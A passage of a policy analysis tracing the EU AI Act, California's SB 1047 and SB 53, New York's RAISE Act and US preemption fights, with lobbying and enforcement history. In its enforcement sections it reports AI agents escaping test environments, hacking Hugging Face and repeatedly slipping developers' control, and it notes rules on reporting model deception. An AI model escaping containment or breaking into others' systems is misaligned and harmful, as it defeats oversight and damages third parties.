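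France's change of position is better evidence of influence. France had brought general-purpose systems into the text in 2022, before Mistral existed, but now wanted to exempt them from binding rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributes the three governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies. That is probably right for France, although other factors may have contributed to the change. France chaired the Council in 2022 and so had to broker a compromise, and ChatGPT had since made language models look far more valuable.

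In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding rules instead of the self-regulation the three governments had sought. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) exempted openly released models from most duties. This was useful to the companies, including Mistral, which had published the weights of its early models. The final Act keeps an exemption for open models, except those that pose systemic risk.

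*Byte by byte* had said in November that the Act had "no teeth left". The observatory's documents are good evidence of what companies wanted, but that verdict came before the negotiations ended and turned out to be too pessimistic.

### What the Act requires

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

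Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

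The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and GPT-4 was probably already above it when negotiators agreed on it.

Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, it requires a safety framework and a report to the AI Office on each model. It also brings back some of the outside scrutiny that Microsoft had resisted. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified.

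Thirteen experts wrote the Code, and more than 1,000 participants gave feedback. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, covered in Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, found that large developers had privileged access. These companies also had unusual bargaining power because a voluntary code needs signatures. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta threatened not to sign without major changes and that Google cast doubt on its participation.

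The second draft of the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final Code requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This gives some support to the complaint that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, though the drafting history does not show that safety groups asked for the change.

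Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it but still has to obey the Act.

### Enforcement and postponement

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries.

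On November 6 the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped test environments, including those that hacked Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the Act requires outside testing of very capable models, which is a stricter reading than its text suggests.

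Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. The Commission has not fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The companies may argue that the Act exempts research before release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules apply once a model escapes its test and affects the European market.

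Safety groups have pushed for tougher enforcement. SaferAI helped organise a letter before the enforcement powers took effect, and The Future Society and others later asked for the full range of penalties, including removal from the market (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by FLI). But the escapes themselves are a simpler explanation for the Commission's questions about the escapes than pressure from these groups.

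The EU has postponed much of the original law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame company lobbying for the delay, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The EU now enforces rules on the models while most of the rules on high-risk uses have yet to begin, which is odd given what the companies asked for in 2022.

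### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

The final Act was more restrictive than the Commission's draft, and more restrictive than having no law. Its duties were narrower than those Parliament wanted, and it did not adopt proposals from the Greens and the Left to treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. Those proposals never had a majority, so it is hard to argue that FLI or anyone else replaced them with something weaker.

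The French draft had already put general-purpose models on the agenda more than six months before ChatGPT's release. But the detailed duties came after ChatGPT. The Council's December 2022 position left the details to the Commission, and in early 2023 Parliament was still setting the subject aside for separate discussion. With negotiations open for another year, Parliament would very probably have added some rules for these models even if FLI had never gone to Brussels.

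FLI most plausibly contributed by helping to make the subject familiar early, so that negotiators had definitions and a case for developers' responsibility ready when ChatGPT was released. ALLAI, Mozilla and others could have supplied much of this. The French presidency's internal papers from early 2022 might show whether Tegmark's hearing mattered, but the published drafts don't. The early work would have mattered more if ChatGPT had come out a year later, after the law was settled.

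### Did the Act delay releases?

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Some products did reach Europe late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handled both images and text in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on Europeans' data.

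Both cases came before the Act's duties on models took effect, and both mainly concerned privacy law. Companies may have been cautious partly because they expected the Act, but that is hard to separate from their other legal concerns. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time in August 2025, days after the duties began, so the duties do not always delay a European release.

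There is even less sign that the Act delayed releases outside the EU. A developer can launch a model in America first and finish its European paperwork later, and that delay in Europe would not stop it from training its next model. FLI itself told negotiators in Brakel and Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (2023) that investment in computing power, data and talent, "not regulation", would decide the fate of European AI. Formal proceedings over the escaped agents could change this if the Commission demands safeguards during internal testing, because a developer would then have to apply them before it had anything to release.

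## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

The legislatures of California and New York passed strict bills, which their governors vetoed or rewrote. Both states now have laws that mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The EU, by contrast, started with a draft that barely mentioned general-purpose models and added duties later.

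Outside groups also had a more formal role in California than in Brussels or Washington. A Californian bill's "sponsors" are organisations that back it and often help to write it, and the legislator who introduces it is called its author.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, had three sponsors: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's successor, describes what developers would have had to do:

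- before training a model, secure it against attack, make sure they could shut it down completely and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm
- before releasing it, assess whether it could cause such harm and add safeguards
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk
- hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying.

A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered. If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

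OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic was less hostile. Amodei later told KQED (2025) that the company had "mixed feelings": it liked the idea but feared that precise testing rules would soon be out of date.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, and that it applied strict standards to even their most basic uses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, but the centre is not a neutral source because its action fund sponsored the bill.

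Newsom's complaint about coverage probably wasn't decisive. The law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues. It differs from the bill he vetoed mainly in that it requires much less of those companies.

### From the governor's experts to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation, but did not endorse any bill.

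Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added transparency duties based on the experts' report. The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode AI (2025) promoted the new text as one that "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The new text already lacked SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its new state board, so most of the retreat from SB 1047 came before the final round of lobbying on SB 53.

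The bill then became stricter for a few weeks. The Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), proposed yearly outside audits to check whether developers were following their own safety plans. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. In early September, days before the final votes, Wiener dropped the audits and weakened much else in the bill.

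| Subject | Earlier drafts, summer 2025 | As passed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None required |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it if it causes death or injury |
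| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney general does it by regulation | A state department makes recommendations to legislators |

The loss of protection for contractors matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. One change broadened the law, which now counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, rather than the 100 in the July draft.

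The committee's September analysis says these amendments addressed "opposition concerns". In the same document, three trade associations thank Wiener for improving the bill. They didn't get everything they wanted. They had also asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, and they thought existing law already protected whistleblowers.

Industry as a whole almost certainly caused much of the weakening, but the documents that would show which company asked for which cut remain secret. The San Francisco Public Press asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry, but he did not respond, and legislative officials withheld it under an exemption in the state's open records law. David Dayen reports in The American Prospect that OpenAI and other large technology firms had input.

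### Supporters and opponents of SB 53

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53. They included groups concerned about catastrophic risks, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, but also labour unions, privacy groups and Common Sense Media. They backed the same bill despite the usual dispute over whether catastrophic risks distract from present harms.

According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Lam Tran, 2025), OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener changed it further.

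Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill openly. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the company spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the weaker text appeared, so the endorsement does not show that the company would have accepted audits or larger fines. However, Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further.

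Some of SB 1047's opponents preferred SB 53 too. Tran names Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Their praise could mean that the new bill was better designed or simply that it would cost developers less. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

### How a voluntary plan became a legal duty

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety for models. If a developer breaks its own rules, misleads the public about them or fails to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties.

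Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The law requires bigger changes from developers that disclosed less. Tran gives the example of Musk's xAI, which critics had accused of secrecy about its safety testing.

The law gave even careful developers some new obligations. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and let staff report dangers anonymously. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the requirement to report such deception a world first, and says that the law creates no new liability for harm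 that AI systems cause.

Anthropic's best argument for SB 53 was that, without legal duties, developers with more powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes cutbacks harder to hide.

Making companies follow plans they write themselves also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a particular test before every release. SB 53 requires the plan to describe how a developer "approaches" various risks, which leaves plenty of room for vagueness.

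### New York's bill and the governor's redraft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached its final form. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that passed was still stricter than SB 53, mainly because it banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

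Governor Kathy Hochul did not respond until December, when she proposed replacing the entire bill with California's law, SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky was the first to report the proposal, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, after its sponsors agreed to amend it the following year. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

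| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's redraft, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if someone may die | 72 hours |
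| Main trigger for a report | Evidence of increased risk | Actual harm | Actual harm, including when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Bores and Gounardes won back more than the 72-hour deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York requires developers to explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to explain how they "approach" risks. New York's wording makes it harder to comply with a vague plan. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, with no equivalent in California, that can write further rules and is funded by fees on large developers.

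The final text still comes largely from California's SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the industry-friendly provisions New York took from SB 53 are about a 95% match for the original. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on using California's approach.

The bill's sponsors could have backed out of the agreement, because the stricter original would have taken effect in March 2026 if the legislature had failed to pass the amendment in time. They kept the agreement, perhaps because breaking it would have invited vetoes of their later bills. Gounardes said he was happy with the outcome but wanted to return to the subject.

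### Lobbying and fundraising in New York

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. It sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs. Leading the Future, a super PAC, ran its first advertisement against Bores months before the New York primary, in the same week that Hochul sent her redraft. One person who had read the redraft told Lapowsky that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul.

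Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election while she was considering the bill. Bores co-hosted an event in October that raised nearly $250,000, much of it from AI experts and engineers. The investor Ron Conway, who backed Leading the Future, and the trade association Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision so that she could collect as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

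The redraft gave companies much of what they had asked for. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul went further than Tech:NYC had requested, and that the association preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. If they are right, industry pressure doesn't fully explain the redraft. President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws that month, and a law that matched California's may have seemed easier to defend.

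These accounts rely mostly on anonymous sources who disliked the redraft. Two of the outlets also have links to AI safety funders. Transformer, which published Lapowsky's article, is linked through Coefficient Giving, and the San Francisco Public Press through a grant from the Tarbell Center. The legislative texts support these accounts of what changed, but the evidence for their explanation of Hochul's reasons is weaker.

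Hochul rewrote the original bill despite clear public support for it. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in support, and cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill.

### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first public accusation under it, saying that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that the dispute was over whether the model was autonomous enough to need the extra measures. The Midas Project replied that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the accusation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's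 office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

A much more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the hack, although The Next Web reports that it did not trigger any of California's disclosure rules.

Without the September 2025 amendments, SB 53 might well have covered the hack. The July draft required developers to report a loss of control that damaged someone's property. The final law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident falls into another reportable category, such as dangerous deception. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered the hack too, because evidence of increased risk was enough to require a report. It would have been in force by then if New York had not amended it.

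In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that developers are still training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents, such as one of these models breaking into another company's systems. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of its support for SB 53, given its behaviour while legislators were considering the bill.

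California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on November 16. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

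Bonta brought two claims under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets him cite violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still be part of the case. But he is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, while a single violation of SB 53 can cost $1 million. That difference would have given him a good reason to base the case mainly on SB 53 if it clearly covered what OpenAI did.

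On November 12 the advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. That demand is far more drastic than any version of either state's bill. SB 53 does not let private parties sue over a developer's failure to comply, and these groups also relied on the unfair competition law.

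New York has been preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect. It hired the first full-time official for its new oversight office in September and set aside $10.4 million, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The office has opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

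Neither state has brought back required audits, although Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. The CBS News article on those laws, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, describes a framework for independent audits and a register of auditors. It mentions no duty on developers to hire an auditor, but its headline makes audits sound compulsory.

### New law or weak template?

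Both states' laws added duties for developers, but both are weaker than bills that their own legislatures passed.

Because SB 1047 had already failed, the stronger law that SB 53 most plausibly displaced was a version of SB 53 with audits and larger fines. Newsom might have signed that version, since his own experts had endorsed independent evaluation. The pressure to remove the audits and reduce the fines came from companies and their trade associations. Encode and the other sponsors do not seem to have wanted these cuts, but they accepted a weaker bill rather than none.

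New York is better evidence for the shield argument. The RAISE Act had passed both houses, but Hochul replaced most of it with text from California's SB 53. Once SB 53 was law, companies that had lobbied against it had good reason to prefer it to the RAISE Act, because they had to comply with it anyway. Safety groups got SB 53, a modest law, passed in California and accidentally supplied the text that weakened New York's stricter bill.

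Without SB 53, Hochul might have found another way to weaken the bill, such as demanding changes clause by clause, or she could have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 made the bill easier to weaken because she could offer a complete law that another Democratic governor had already signed. New York probably lost some of its stricter provisions as a result, but SB 53 may also have made her more willing to sign a bill at all.

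The sponsors of SB 53 have a stronger claim to credit for it than the Future of Life Institute has for the EU's rules. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group whose report supplied the basis for SB 53, and without SB 1047 Newsom would have had little reason to convene the group when he did. But Wiener wrote both bills and was probably harder to replace than any one sponsor. How much of the text the sponsors drafted is also secret, as is which company asked for which amendment.

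So far, passing modest laws has not stopped politicians from pursuing stronger ones. Illinois has passed a law with stronger requirements than California's, and Hochul says she wants to build on the RAISE Act, possibly with a "kill switch" rule (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The July hack probably caused much of this renewed interest, though having laws to amend may have helped.

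Neither law lets officials stop a developer from training or releasing a model. The original RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases might have delayed some products, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. SB 1047 was the only one of these bills that required safeguards before training began, so it would have had the best chance of changing how developers build their models and perhaps how fast they build them.

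## The campaign to override US state AI laws

Trade associations and free-market groups spent much of 2025 and 2026 asking Congress to override state AI laws, while safety groups, privacy groups and many state officials opposed them. The campaign began before either California's or New York's governor had signed a frontier AI law, but those two laws soon became one of its main targets.

### One rulebook or fifty

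In January 2026, more than 40 organisations signed a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking it to override state rules temporarily while it writes a national law. They argued that conflicting state rules raise prices, that start-ups can't afford to comply with all of them, and that a few states end up setting policy for the whole country. The signatories included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, the Abundance Institute (a think tank that promotes new technologies) and Build American AI (the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future).

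The argument about start-ups hardly applies to frontier laws, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The complaint that state laws conflict is also weak here, because New York copied most of its text from California. The argument that a few states set national policy is stronger. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and Ohio, so California's rules affect how it treats customers everywhere.

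Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the privacy group EPIC have all criticised preemption, though they want different things. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. ARI objects to restricting what states can do while the technology is changing. Encode has been more willing to discuss a federal replacement for state laws.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress would replace the state laws it overrode. Supporters of preemption present it as a way to give Congress time to do so. Opponents suspect that companies would lose interest in a federal law as soon as the state laws were gone.

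### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its November 2025 paper *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* uses two calculations to estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

- Cheaper contracts would save $39 billion. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, which together would cut costs by 3%.
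- Extra tax would bring in $561 billion. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA adds up the gain for each year, about $3.2 trillion in all, and assumes that the government would collect 17.3% of it.

CCIA's tax calculation is seriously flawed because it credits preemption with the entire gain that Penn Wharton forecast from AI. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 under state laws, but CCIA itself claims only that those laws would push "most" of the benefits further into the future. If preemption were responsible for a fifth of the gain, the extra tax would be about $112 billion.

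The estimate also depends on the method used. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. That version assumed a flat gain of $120 billion in GDP each year, while in the later one the gain grows from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035.

Neither version of the estimate separates frontier laws from other AI laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects, and its examples involve contractors who can't use the same tool in two states. Requiring a few large developers to publish safety plans would not cause that problem. The estimate therefore provides very little evidence about whether frontier rules slow development.

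### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Putting the ban in a budget bill improved its chances because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes if opponents try to block them. The ban came with no federal rules. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, criticised the ban because it would replace state and local laws "with nothing".

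Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban on state AI laws because budget bills have to stick to budget matters. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, his first version mentioned federal broadband grants only in passing. He tied the ban more closely to those grants after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, raised concerns. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing their share of $500 million in new money, and probably of the whole $42.5 billion programme.

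On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The proposed moratorium threatened frontier rules more than any later attempt did, because the states had barely started writing them. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act only weeks earlier, and Scott Wiener added transparency duties to California's SB 53 in the same month as the Senate vote. A moratorium would not have stopped either legislature from passing its bill, but the governors would have had little reason to sign laws that could cost their states broadband money.

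### Who can claim the 99 votes?

The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption, because once it was clear that the provision would fail, senators who liked it had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz voted with the 99, yet within five months he was backing another moratorium. In a law article, Hung (2026) accurately calls the vote a "clear rejection" of the ten-year ban, but it was less clearly a rejection of preemption in general.

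Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, at least four Republicans had to join them. The outcome therefore depended on what persuaded a few Republicans to vote for removal.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has the best claim to having defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) credits her with leading the effort against it. But on June 29, two days before the vote, she had agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day, and the 99 to 1 vote followed within hours. To explain the result, we would have to know why she changed her mind.

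Before Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, child safety groups objected that its exemptions were too weak. The claim that they influenced her therefore passes a hoop test, and it gets some support from her stated concerns, which included children as well as musicians and conservatives. However, Tennessee's music industry wanted much the same thing from her. Campaigners for children also did not all agree about preemption, and the head of Stop Child Predators signed the January 2026 letter in favour of it.

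State officials acted earlier. Attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders opposing a broad moratorium, and Colorado's sent a further letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. Seventeen Republican governors also objected in the last week of June. Their opposition made it politically safer for Republican senators to disagree with their leaders, and it helps explain why Cruz needed a compromise, but not why the compromise collapsed on June 30.

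AI safety groups have the weakest claim of the four to credit for the moratorium's defeat. Encode and ARI campaigned against it and may have helped keep a broad coalition together. But Blackburn's stated reasons were not about catastrophic risk, and the sequence of events doesn't suggest that these groups in particular made the difference. Private messages to Senate offices could change this assessment.

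The Senate parliamentarian also contributed to the defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws. To comply with the budget rules, Cruz tied the ban to broadband grants, which gave senators from rural states a second reason to dislike it.

The moratorium probably faced more opposition than was needed to defeat it. If so, it would still have failed had any one outside group stayed out, and even Blackburn may not have been essential if four other Republicans were ready to vote against it. Each group can truthfully say that it fought the moratorium and won, but that doesn't show the moratorium would have survived without that group.

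### From the defence bill to the FTC

By late 2025, President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported another moratorium, either through the annual defence bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). CCIA published its $600 billion estimate while Congress was considering the defence bill. Two days earlier, a letter published by the office of Democratic representative Doris Matsui (2025) had urged congressional leaders to keep a moratorium out of the bill, and they did. A moratorium as broad as the first would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 just before the law took effect.

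Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that conflicted with federal policy and withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. The order made exceptions for child safety, state purchasing of AI and data centres, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it made none for frontier safety.

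An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Butler pointed out at the time. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

The administration had more success against laws that were not yet in force. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. It might have failed anyway, but the letter is unusually direct evidence of pressure on a named bill. Republican voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's position, since he unseated a state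 senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

Colorado also replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The 2024 Act was not aimed at frontier developers, but other states could see that they might face similar lawsuits over their own AI laws.

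On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, its framework had seven parts, the first on protecting children. Matt Schruers, president of the tech trade group CCIA, praised its urgency, while the privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework was only a recommendation, so it did not change state frontier AI laws.

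In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's to the extent that they conflict with a federal scheme. This is implied preemption, which a court finds by comparing state and federal law. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the moratorium would have been express preemption, because Congress would have written the override into the statute. Implied preemption would be harder to use against state laws on frontier models, because there is hardly any federal law on those models for them to conflict with. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

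### The FRONTIER Act

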